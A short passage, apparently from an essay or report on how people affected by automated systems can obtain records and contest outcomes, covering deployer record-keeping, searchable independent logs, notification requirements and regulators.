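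Deployers may not hold much information about the people their systems affect either. In a survey by Chappidi and colleagues, only 9% of respondents said their organisation recorded information about people affected by the system's results, other than users and other organisations' employees. People also can't ask for a system's records if they don't know it exists. Solove gives the example of the Medical Information Bureau, which many people don't know exists, although American insurers use its files to assess applicants.

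Independent logs and regulators are the most promising arrangements for third parties, if the law also requires deployers to tell people when a system has led to action against them. The logs would have to be searchable by time and place, because a cyclist injured by a self-driving car may know only when and where it hit them. The requirement to tell people wouldn't help those who never learn that there was anything to contest, such as someone who is never shown certain flats on a housing website. Only a regulator or an organisation that runs staged tests is likely to detect such cases.
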